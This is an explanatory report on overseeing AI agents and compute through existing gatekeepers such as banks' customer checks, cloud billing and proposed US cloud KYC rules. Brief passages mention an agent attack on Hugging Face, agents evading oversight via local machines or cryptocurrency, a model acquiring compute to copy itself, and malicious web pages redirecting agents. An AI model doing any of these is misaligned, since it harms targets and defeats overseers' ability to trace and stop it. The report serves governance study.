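# Using existing infrastructure to oversee AI agents and computing power

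## What oversight needs, and the argument for reusing systems that exist

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and order supplies. The models behind them need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments and researchers want to oversee both agents and compute. Some propose new protocols and institutions, while others would give the task to organisations that already check people, firms and software: banks, card networks, cloud providers (companies that rent out servers over a network), telephone companies, app stores and the bodies that certify websites.

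Reusing existing systems is appealing partly because laws written specifically for AI fit agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act is based on the assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that its makers and users have clear roles. Both assumptions hold less well for an agent that picks its own tools and adapts as it works.

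### Four things an overseer needs

An overseer has to find out who is responsible for an agent, what that person authorised and what the agent did. Somebody must also be able to stop the agent.

Responsibility comes first because the law does not treat agents as persons. It has to fall on a principal, the person or company that an agent acts for and that can answer for its actions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the link between agent and principal to a licence plate, which ties a car to a driver through a registry without displaying the driver's name. This link can be hard to establish after an incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that an operator who hides the evidence could leave the victims of a later attack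 with no one to pursue.

Oversight needs one record of an agent's authorisation and another of its conduct. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, with instructions to stock what employees wanted and make a profit. Even a perfect identity check would not have caught the mistakes that followed, because everyone already knew who the principal was and what the instructions were. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, and a later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

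Evidence about stopping agents is the scarcest kind. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public items on agents and found that evidence of what agents had done was much easier to inspect than evidence that anyone had intervened or repaired an error. Logs alone are therefore not enough for oversight. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), records are useful to a regulator or in a liability case only if they show who controlled each part of a task, what evidence was available and when someone could have stepped in.

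### Compute and agents are different targets

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can oversee compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. AI chips are physical goods that inspectors can count, owners can keep others from using them, engineers can state their capacity in operations per second, and the supply chain that makes them has a few bottlenecks. Ownership is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

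The biggest users are few as well, though they often don't own the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, rents nearly all of its hardware. But Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. "Few, large and visible" therefore describes the owners and largest users of compute better than it describes everyone else who rents it. To learn about these other renters, an overseer depends on what cloud providers know about their customers. The quantity of compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an overseer can learn little from it about any particular act.

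Agents are many and small, but their number is hard to estimate and the most quoted figures are misleading. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report for the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That total includes the crawlers that collect text for search engines and AI training. The security firm Human Security separated the categories for 2025. According to the summary of its data in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Reported growth rates range from 1,700% in Hadfield and colleagues' article to nearly 8,000% in Osmonbekov (2026), *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, and must be this high partly because the base is so small. Even so, they suggest a population too large for an overseer to inspect one by one.

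Agents are harder to identify because an operator can clone one, split it into diverging versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work equally for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds and one that exists for 20 years. Most organisations are far from meeting that standard. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own. The others run them on shared access keys or human staff's credentials.

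### A purchasing agent at a small firm

Suppose a joinery firm with eight employees wants an agent to keep its workshop stocked with timber and fittings within a monthly budget. The owner installs the agent from an app store. In its first weeks, the agent rents a server to compare prices, pays a supplier, opens a website where sawmills can post quotes, and phones one of the sawmills about a late delivery.

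The app store would learn which developer published the agent and how the version under review behaved, but not what the joinery later told it to buy. The cloud provider would learn from the server rental who pays the bill and how much compute the account uses. The bank would already know the firm's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, from a know-your-customer (KYC) check carried out long before the agent arrived. KYC is the duty to establish who a customer is before serving them, and to watch for suspicious use. The payment would show the bank and the card network an amount, a payee and a time. If the joinery had issued a payment token, a substitute for a card number that the issuer can limit to one agent, merchant or amount, the card network would also learn part of what the owner had authorised.

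For the website, the agent needs a certificate authority, an organisation that signs digital certificates stating that a cryptographic key belongs to a named party. From an ordinary request, the authority would learn little beyond the fact that the applicant controls the site's address. The phone company would learn which subscriber placed the call. It could add a call attestation, a signed statement of how sure it is that the caller may use the number shown. The attestation does not indicate whether a person or a machine is speaking.

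Each of these operators can also stop part of the agent's activity. The store can withdraw the app, the provider can shut down the server, the bank can hold the payment, and the phone company can block the number. The certificate authority can revoke a credential so that others stop accepting it. Only shutting down the server might halt the agent itself, and only if the agent runs there rather than on a computer in the workshop. No one has a complete record of what the agent did. If it fell for a fake sawmill and ordered ten times the timber the firm needed, each of the five operators would see only one part of what happened, and that part would look unremarkable.

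### The argument for reuse and its five premises

Lawyers call an outsider whom the state enlists in this way a gatekeeper, meaning an intermediary who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding support from it, as an accountant does by refusing to sign a false report. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out four tests that the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1986 for deciding when to compel a gatekeeper to act. The misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must be unable to deter it; private incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak; the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has; and the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties.

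Applied to agents and compute, the argument for reuse rests on five premises that cover much of the same ground.

1. *Reach*: the activity passes through the system. Reach is the share of the activity of interest that does so.
2. *Fit*: the system's checks reveal what oversight needs. Fit is how far the thing that a system checks is the thing an overseer has to know.
3. *Added cost*: the extra duty is cheap. Added cost is what the AI duty costs beyond existing spending on the system, whoever pays it.
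4. *Evasion*: going round the system is hard. Evasion means avoiding it, or passing its checks falsely.
5. *Capture*: the operator will keep to the purpose. Capture is the use of a system's power by its operator, a government or an interest group for ends other than the stated one.

Precedent suggests that all five can hold at once. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes how American agencies make large firms police smaller ones. For instance, the consumer finance regulator ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres. Enlisting businesses was also crucial to introducing the personal income tax. An agency that already supervises a large firm can add a duty more easily than it can start supervising a new class of firms, and the large firm can hurt an offender by ceasing to do business with it.

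A firm that already screens its customers' material should be able to screen for one more thing at little expense, but a duty that falls only on such firms gives them a reason to screen less. Early internet law created a similar incentive. In 1991 a court let off the online service CompuServe, which it wrongly took to be a passive conduit. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, another online service, to the stricter liability of a publisher because it had undertaken to screen messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the decision the next year.

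In Zittrain's account, evasion has been the most damaging problem. Copyright owners won their case against the file-sharing company Grokster in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer programs connected users directly and left no central service to shut down. Agents can escape oversight in similar ways. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs on its owner's machine, and Hadfield and colleagues expect that an agent shut out of the payment system might turn to cryptocurrency.

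On capture, *The New Gatekeepers* warns that conscripted firms could come to exercise "unaccountable authority" because they make enforcement decisions without the public consultation and transparency that accompany an agency's rules. Operators can also undermine oversight through neglect. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites but, Chan and colleagues report, often did not carry out the checks that the seals implied. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

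The premises work together, so strength in four does not make up for collapse in the fifth. A rough formula shows why. If fit stands for the chance that a check reveals a wrong, and evasion for the share of wrongdoers who get round it, then

share of wrongdoing caught = reach × fit × (1 − evasion)

With reach and fit at 90% and evasion at 10%, the system catches about 73%. If fit drops to 5% and the rest stays the same, it catches about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula overstates how much the system catches because it treats evasion as random, when the people with the most to hide will try hardest to evade it. Added cost and capture are then subtracted. A system can catch nearly everything and still cost more than the harm it prevents, and if a government turns it against lawful businesses, high reach makes the damage worse.

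When failures are milder, combining systems can help. The bank knows who owns the joinery and the certificate authority does not, so together they could support an inquiry that neither could support alone. But somebody would have to combine the records, which adds cost and creates a new power that someone could misuse.

### The case for infrastructure of its own

Chan and colleagues instead propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate how agents affect the world around them. Agent infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras, whereas training an agent to behave is like driver education. Their main precedent is HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Shops, banks and courts existed before the web, but extending their checks would not have let a stranger send a card number safely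 across an open network. That took a protocol, and online commerce worth trillions of dollars now depends on it.

The argument is strongest where agents differ from the people today's identity systems were built for. Otsuka and colleagues hold that relaxing or extending systems made for humans cannot produce identity for agents. An agent is easy to copy, often keeps no memory between sessions, and may respond differently to the same input. A credential for the joinery's agent would work for every copy that held the key, and it would remain valid after a malicious web page had given the agent new instructions.

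This objection to reuse is serious and mainly concerns fit. But it applies almost as strongly to a purpose-built identifier, which would also establish what an agent is but not what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues themselves conclude that more engineering alone will not close the gap.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Chan and colleagues allow that agent infrastructure may be new "or simply extensions of existing systems and protocols", and they discuss what already exists for each of its three functions.

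| Function | What Chan and colleagues propose | Existing systems they point to | What those systems lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: linking actions and properties to agents, users or others | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | KYC at banks, account logins, website certificates | A way for agents to authenticate each other; links between an agent and the sub-agents it creates |
| Interaction: shaping how agents deal with others | Separate channels for agents, oversight layers, agent-to-agent communication, commitment devices | Segregated card-data systems, account freezes, escrow | Reliable separation of agents from other software |
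| Response: detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting, rollbacks | Bug bounties, banks' power to void fraudulent payments | Reports from agents themselves; an undo function outside a few fields |

One of their examples is an internet phone call that carries the identity of the person controlling the agent, which is close to what call attestation could become. HTTPS also extended an existing system, putting encryption under the web's protocol and relying on certificate authorities to vouch for sites. Recent proposals follow the same pattern. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes work by South and colleagues that adds agent credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with" buttons. Hadfield and colleagues say their scheme for registering agents could begin with existing and proposed standards and without new legislation.

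The remaining dispute is partly about speed. A new protocol is of little use until others adopt it, whereas banks and phone companies already have customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agent providers may never settle on common standards and that existing institutions may adapt too slowly. Wide adoption can also preserve a bad design. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce where traffic should be sent, has no built-in way to verify those announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, and networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol. Chan and colleagues offer this as a warning to designers of new infrastructure, but it applies at least as much to anyone adding a new duty to an old system whose flaws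 are already hard to remove.

New systems are most clearly needed where no existing operator stands between the parties. If the joinery's agent asks a freight agent to arrange delivery, and the freight agent starts three more agents to negotiate with hauliers, the agents may not deal with a bank, phone company or app store until someone pays. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let a haulier at the end of that chain verify that the joinery's owner had authorised the order.

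## What customer checks at banks cost and what they catch

Banks run the oldest large system of KYC checks. The main US statute, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970, and Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe US policy since then as largely a "one-way ratchet" whose aims and scope keep growing. Proposals to check cloud providers' customers borrow heavily from banking, so the banks' record is the best available test of the premises that an extra duty costs little and that evasion is hard.

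### From passport to report

The checks exist to stop money laundering, which means disguising criminal income as legitimate. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, sets the international standards, and about 180 countries have accepted them. If the joinery opened an account, a bank following these standards would take five steps.

1. *Identify the customer.* The bank establishes that the firm exists and that the person applying is who she claims to be. Good evidence would be a certified copy of her passport's photo page, meaning that a notary or similar official has vouched for the copy, along with utility bills that show her address.
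2. *Find the beneficial owner.* If a holding company owns the joinery, the bank looks through it, and through any company behind that, until it reaches a natural person.
3. *Rate the risk.* Under what FATF calls a risk-based approach, a local joinery gets a light check. A company with business in a country known for corruption gets a closer one.
4. *Monitor transactions.* Staff and software compare payments with what the bank expects of such a customer. Monthly timber bills are unremarkable, but large sums that arrive from abroad and leave the same day are not.
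5. *Report suspicions.* The bank files a suspicious-activity report with a government unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000.

Only monitoring and reporting cover what a customer does, and only when it shows up in payments. The other steps establish who the customer is and estimate how much risk they pose.

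### Researchers posing as customers

Prosecutions are a poor guide to how often these checks fail, because they cover only the cases that came to light. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* reports an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers tried to buy shell companies, which have a legal identity but little or no business of their own. Most shell companies are lawful, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is useful for hiding money. The researchers sent 7,466 emails under the names of 21 invented consultants to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking what each firm charged and which identity documents it needed.

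The researchers varied the rest of the email at random. The baseline customer lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. A second worked in government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan, which should have suggested corruption. A third worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and came from a country that the researchers expected firms to associate with terrorism. Other emails quoted the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

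Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers also calculated the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an untraceable company.

| Customer's email | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Suggests corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |
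| Quotes the international rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties (in the US, from the tax authority) | 13.2 | 13.2 |

An obvious corruption risk made almost no difference. Offering extra money cut the share of firms that asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. About half the international emails and 77% of the American ones got no answer. This silence was probably not a quiet way of turning away suspicious customers, because more than 90% of the silent firms also ignored a harmless follow-up question about whether they were still in business.

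Firms in tax havens did best at checking customers: a customer had to approach about 25 of them to get an untraceable company, compared with about 8 in rich countries. In the US sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified identification. The United States did not license or regulate these firms, so the American result mainly shows what happens when nobody enforces a duty. Several countries that did regulate them had near-perfect records. Private firms can evidently do these checks, and results from poorer countries suggest that enforcement need not be expensive.

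Official inspections of countries were a poor guide to how their firms behaved. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms with the grades that FATF had given their countries. Grades for customer checks at banks and at other businesses predicted almost none of the variation between firms, and grades for beneficial-ownership rules predicted less than 4%.

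Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?* (2024) extends the method to banks. The researchers registered a dozen real companies, in places ranging from New Zealand to Papua New Guinea and the British Virgin Islands, and sent more than 15,000 emails asking 5,000 banks for corporate accounts. They also varied the companies' stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether higher revenue tempted the banks. The banks' responses varied slightly with risk but not with revenue. The researchers suspect that staff follow the same script out of habit, whoever writes to them.

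About a third of the replies that requested documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), which describes an earlier draft. Any representative's passport would apparently have been enough. Both experiments recorded email replies rather than completed sales or opened accounts, so some banks may have asked harder questions later.

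### What the checks cost and how much money they stop

Dutch banks told the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) that compliance cost them €1.16 billion in 2021 and about €1.6 billion in 2024, when eight banks had the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff on the work. Their reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. In 2024 they spent roughly €3,000 per report, although the money also paid for checks that led to no report. Dutch banks have to report at a lower threshold than banks elsewhere in Europe, but new EU rules will end this difference in 2027.

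Estimates of the worldwide cost are much less reliable. ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* gives $213.9 billion for 2020 and $274.1 billion for 2022. IFC Review attributes the 2020 figure to LexisNexis, a company that sells compliance services. An older Heritage Foundation estimate put the American cost at $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with those worldwide totals.

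In the best-known comparison of costs and results, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol estimates that the rules help authorities intercept less than 0.1% of criminal money and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what they recover. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Other estimates of the share intercepted are higher but still small. Pol cites 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency, in 2016 in *Ron Pol details his research*.

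The share of laundered money that authorities intercept is hard to estimate because they can count what they seize, but nobody can count what criminals earn. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that there are no credible estimates of the total laundered, globally or nationally. Joffe Trust's *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026) calls the British crime agency's figure of "hundreds of billions" too broad. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings not definitive. Bad data make the exact rate unknowable, but they don't make a high rate plausible. Even if the true rate were ten times Pol's estimate, authorities would be intercepting only about 1%.

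These sums also cover the whole system of customer checks. A bank that already has thousands of compliance staff would probably spend little more to take on an AI duty, but a cloud provider that had never checked beneficial owners would first have to build much of that system.

### Deterrence and evidence

Seizures may be the wrong measure of success. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that anti-money-laundering rules work mainly by forcing criminals to take detours that make crime more expensive. The argument is sound in principle, because rules can deter crime without leading to seizures. The experiment with company-formation firms supports it a little, since a customer who looked like a terrorist financier had to approach about seven more firms than the baseline customer. But sending seven more emails is a small obstacle, and an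 AI agent could do it in seconds.

Broader evidence of deterrence is missing. Nazzari and Reuter's research review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but did find evidence that the system helps to enforce the law against criminal enterprises. According to the summary of the American findings in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), banks' reports often add details or corroboration to investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers.

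The checks may therefore be useful even though they intercept little. Their best-supported benefit is a trail for investigators who already have a suspect. Overseers of AI should likewise expect such checks to help much more with tracing an agent to its principal after an incident than with preventing one.

Even that benefit depends on somebody reading the reports. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch intelligence unit does not know which reports it has dealt with and does not assess their quality. Banks have an incentive to over-report because they can be fined for failing to file a report, while filing a needless one costs them little.

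Banks also earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines for laundering violations, and studies find that the fines leave share prices unchanged or slightly higher. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes how TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The bank had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored, though its compliance programme looked adequate on paper. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks more by outcomes than by procedure and to reserve enforcement for serious or systemic failures.

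### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank can investigate a risky customer or refuse them. Refusing is often cheaper, and in the bank experiment, banks tended to give the riskiest companies a plain yes or no instead of asking closer questions. Refusing whole groups of customers instead of investigating them is known as de-risking. Financial institutions commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries. South Sudan, which has been unable to meet FATF's standards, has trouble obtaining international finance.

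In the Netherlands, mosques and migrant churches told the Court of Audit that banks had refused them accounts, closed existing ones or blocked transfers abroad. Banks questioned mosques about ordinary transactions that involved neither cash nor foreign transfers, while the Catholic and Protestant churches in the audit reported nothing similar. Of the reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far above the share of people with a migration background. The auditors regard this as a possible sign of discrimination but could not explain it. Most restaurants, bars and hotels did not find the checks especially strict, although they are also high-risk businesses.

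Compliance budgets leave out the harm done by this kind of discrimination. The same discrimination would probably occur in AI, because a provider that earns little from a small foreign start-up and faces heavy penalties for one bad customer has good reason to turn the start-up away.

### Stolen and forged documents

Every firm that checks its customers' identities ends up holding passport scans, addresses and ownership records. Investigators can use these records later only if firms keep them. The records are also worth stealing, because a scan that one firm accepted may be accepted by another. Extending KYC to another industry increases the number of firms that thieves can steal them from.

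AI makes forgery easier too. Someone opening an account remotely typically photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software checks that the two match. Image generators can produce both, and if one forger made both, a match doesn't show that either is real. Even before such tools existed, Findley and colleagues' first experiment counted requests for uncertified copies as only partial compliance, because uncertified copies are easier to fake. About a quarter of the replies they received fell into this category, asking for some identification but not for certified copies, and those checks are weaker now than they were then.

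Stronger checks rely less on appearance. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed, and a generated picture cannot reproduce the signature. But a stand-in, a real person who lends their identity to a company's hidden owner, can present a genuine passport. To catch a stand-in, the bank needs independent information about who owns the company.

### The American ownership register

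Information about a company's beneficial owners can come from a police investigation, the firm that set up the company or a government register. When Findley and colleagues ran their first experiment, they knew of only one register, in Jersey, that recorded beneficial owners. Several countries have since created their own.

The United States created a register of companies' beneficial owners and then largely dismantled it. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto, and reporting began in January 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the original rule covered tens of millions of companies. FinCEN exempted domestic companies in an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Foreign companies that register to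 do business in a US state must still report, but only their non-American owners. Bramwell's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the change would relieve "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security.

FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information that Americans had already filed, so a later government would have to collect it again to restore the register. Dishonest owners can file false information, but a register still gives investigators a second statement to compare with what the customer told the bank. Without it, they depend more on the firms that form companies, and in the experiment American firms almost never asked for certified identification. Firms in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, which are the most likely to sell companies to foreigners, were among the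 readiest to offer untraceable ones. The new exemption covers a domestic company even if its owner lives abroad, so an American cloud provider cannot use the federal register to find out whether a foreign buyer is behind a Delaware customer.

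## Customer checks at cloud providers

The United States has proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers much as banks do, but the proposal has not become law. Without such a requirement, providers ask customers for little information. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what providers collected before opening an account, respondents described no common practice beyond an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

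### What a provider can observe

A provider learns much more once the customer starts using the account. Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour, so their billing systems record which type of chip each customer rents, how many and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that large customers also specify how they want the chips networked. These details tend to differ between training a model and running a finished one. Patterns in network traffic might also help tell the two apart, though Egan and Heim left that for later research.

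Providers can gather all this without opening a customer's files, which their contracts generally forbid. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the provider has no technical means of seeing the customer's data. A provider therefore doesn't know which model a customer is training or running, or for whom. It can ask, but Egan and Heim concede that it would struggle to verify the answer.

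Nothing on the joinery's bill distinguishes an agent shopping for timber from the firm's website or its bookkeeping.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed using billing records to decide which customers to check. Providers would convert each customer's chip-hours into a running total of operations and would not check small customers. The threshold for requiring an identity check would initially be about the compute used to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. Providers would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check.

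Cloud providers would check customers much as banks do. Each customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the compute. The provider would then watch for use that did not match this description, for example if a customer had said it would run a model but appeared to be training one. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those with unexplained funding or those ordering far more compute than leading models normally need. The government could order the provider to pause or end service.

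A cloud provider sells access by the hour and can stop at any time, which is the main advantage of this approach over export controls. Heim and Egan (2023) note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, that nobody can monitor or halt the use of a chip once it has gone abroad.

Egan and Heim expected the scheme to be cheap because it would affect few customers. They thought most users would stay far below the threshold or go far above it. Customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually have to negotiate with a sales team, which may already vet them to make sure they can pay.

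The scheme covered the compute used to develop models but not to run them, so it was not designed for agents. Egan and Heim did mention in a footnote that an AI model might try to acquire compute for itself, perhaps to make copies, and wanted providers to confirm that every such customer was a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an agent that applied in its own name, but not one that used its principal's account.

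### What training runs and agents look like on a bill

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an initial reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Egan supported. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14, and the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

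The developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs about $139 million. The same arithmetic gives the figures for smaller jobs.

| Job | Chip-hours | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | 32,000 |
| Training run of 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | 3,200 |
| Training run of 10^24 operations | 690,000 | 320 |
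| Agent on one eight-chip server | 17,000 | 8 |

Any provider would notice a customer who rented 32,000 chips for three months. The eight-chip server is harder to notice, because it would have to run for about 990 years to use as much compute, and a hospital analysing scans might rent the same machine. Many agents are even harder to notice. The joinery's agent probably runs on an ordinary server and sends requests to a model that an AI company hosts elsewhere. The heavy computing then appears on the AI company's bill, combined with that of all its other users.

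Cloud billing gives an overseer a good way to monitor training if the developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Many agents also run on rented servers, but cloud providers cannot distinguish them from other workloads, and a compute threshold does not help identify them. To be sure who is behind an agent, an overseer would need to know the identity of every cloud customer.

The threshold is also dated. At the same efficiency, the chips OpenAI was using in December 2025, equivalent to an estimated 1.7 million H100s, could finish a 10^26-operation run in less than two days. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, partly because better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute. But lowering it makes training runs harder to spot. At 10^24 operations, the provider would have to find one customer with 320 chips among many of similar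 size.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The American government first became interested in cloud customers because of hacking. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers to get a domestic internet address, and that the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's 2023 order added reports on AI training. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the checks and reports in a rule it proposed on 29 January 2024.

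The proposal's core requirement was that every American provider of IaaS run a customer identification programme. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect a name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would have to collect the same details for foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers could choose how to verify these details, but would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify their programme to the department every year.

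Foreign resellers, which rent servers from an American provider and sublet them, would have needed their own programmes for checking customers. Their American suppliers would have had to collect evidence of these programmes and drop a reseller within 30 days if it failed to correct known faults. The Secretary of Commerce could also have barred providers from serving particular foreigners, or customers in a whole country, if there were reasonable grounds to link them to malicious hacking.

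The AI provisions dealt only with training. A provider that knew a foreigner was using its servers to train a large model with potential uses in hacking would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip, the customer's security practices and any theft of model weights in the previous four years. The rule set no compute threshold; the department planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Wilful violations could have led to fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

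For agents, the identification programme mattered more than the AI provisions because it covered rentals of any size. If the joinery were Canadian, it would have had to name its owner to rent even the smallest server from an American provider. The provider still would not have known about the agent, but an investigator with the server's address could have traced the server to a person. An American joinery would have been exempt once the provider established that all its owners were American.

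*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that officials aimed to issue final rules before the end of 2024. They appear never to have done so, as AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the original instruction to require training reports. The Commerce Department has since acted on a narrower problem. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

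### Objections to the rule

The department estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because the department did not know how many firms resold American cloud services, so it put the number of affected companies between 25 and 1,837. It assumed that identifying a customer would take an employee 20 minutes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, compared the resulting cost of $39 per customer with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review.

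Both figures are poor guides to the cost of these checks. Twenty minutes might be enough to examine a passport, but not to trace a chain of holding companies. Banks have to do more than the rule asked of cloud providers, who would not have had to collect national identity numbers. Allison and Triolo put the worldwide market for IaaS at about $180 billion, so the department's highest cost estimate is about 0.1% of sales. If that estimate rose in proportion to the banks' figures, it would be between 1% and 11% of sales. Small firms would be affected most. Four large providers dominate the market, but about 99% of the resellers in the department's upper estimate have fewer than 500 employees.

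The coalition's privacy objection is stronger. To verify foreign customers, a provider must first find out who is foreign, and a provider that fears a heavy fine will probably check everybody. The coalition warned that people would in effect have to "get a license to use the Internet". The proposal would have required providers to collect basic details from all prospective customers and investigate claims to be American. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to include proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another address, and the coalition feared that this would extend to the private networks people use to protect themselves online.

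Critics also doubted that the checks would stop hackers. The coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in September 2023 that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. Checking new customers does little against hackers who take over existing customers' accounts. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. The SolarWinds attackers, whose success prompted the original order, got in partly by hijacking services that Microsoft already managed for its customers.

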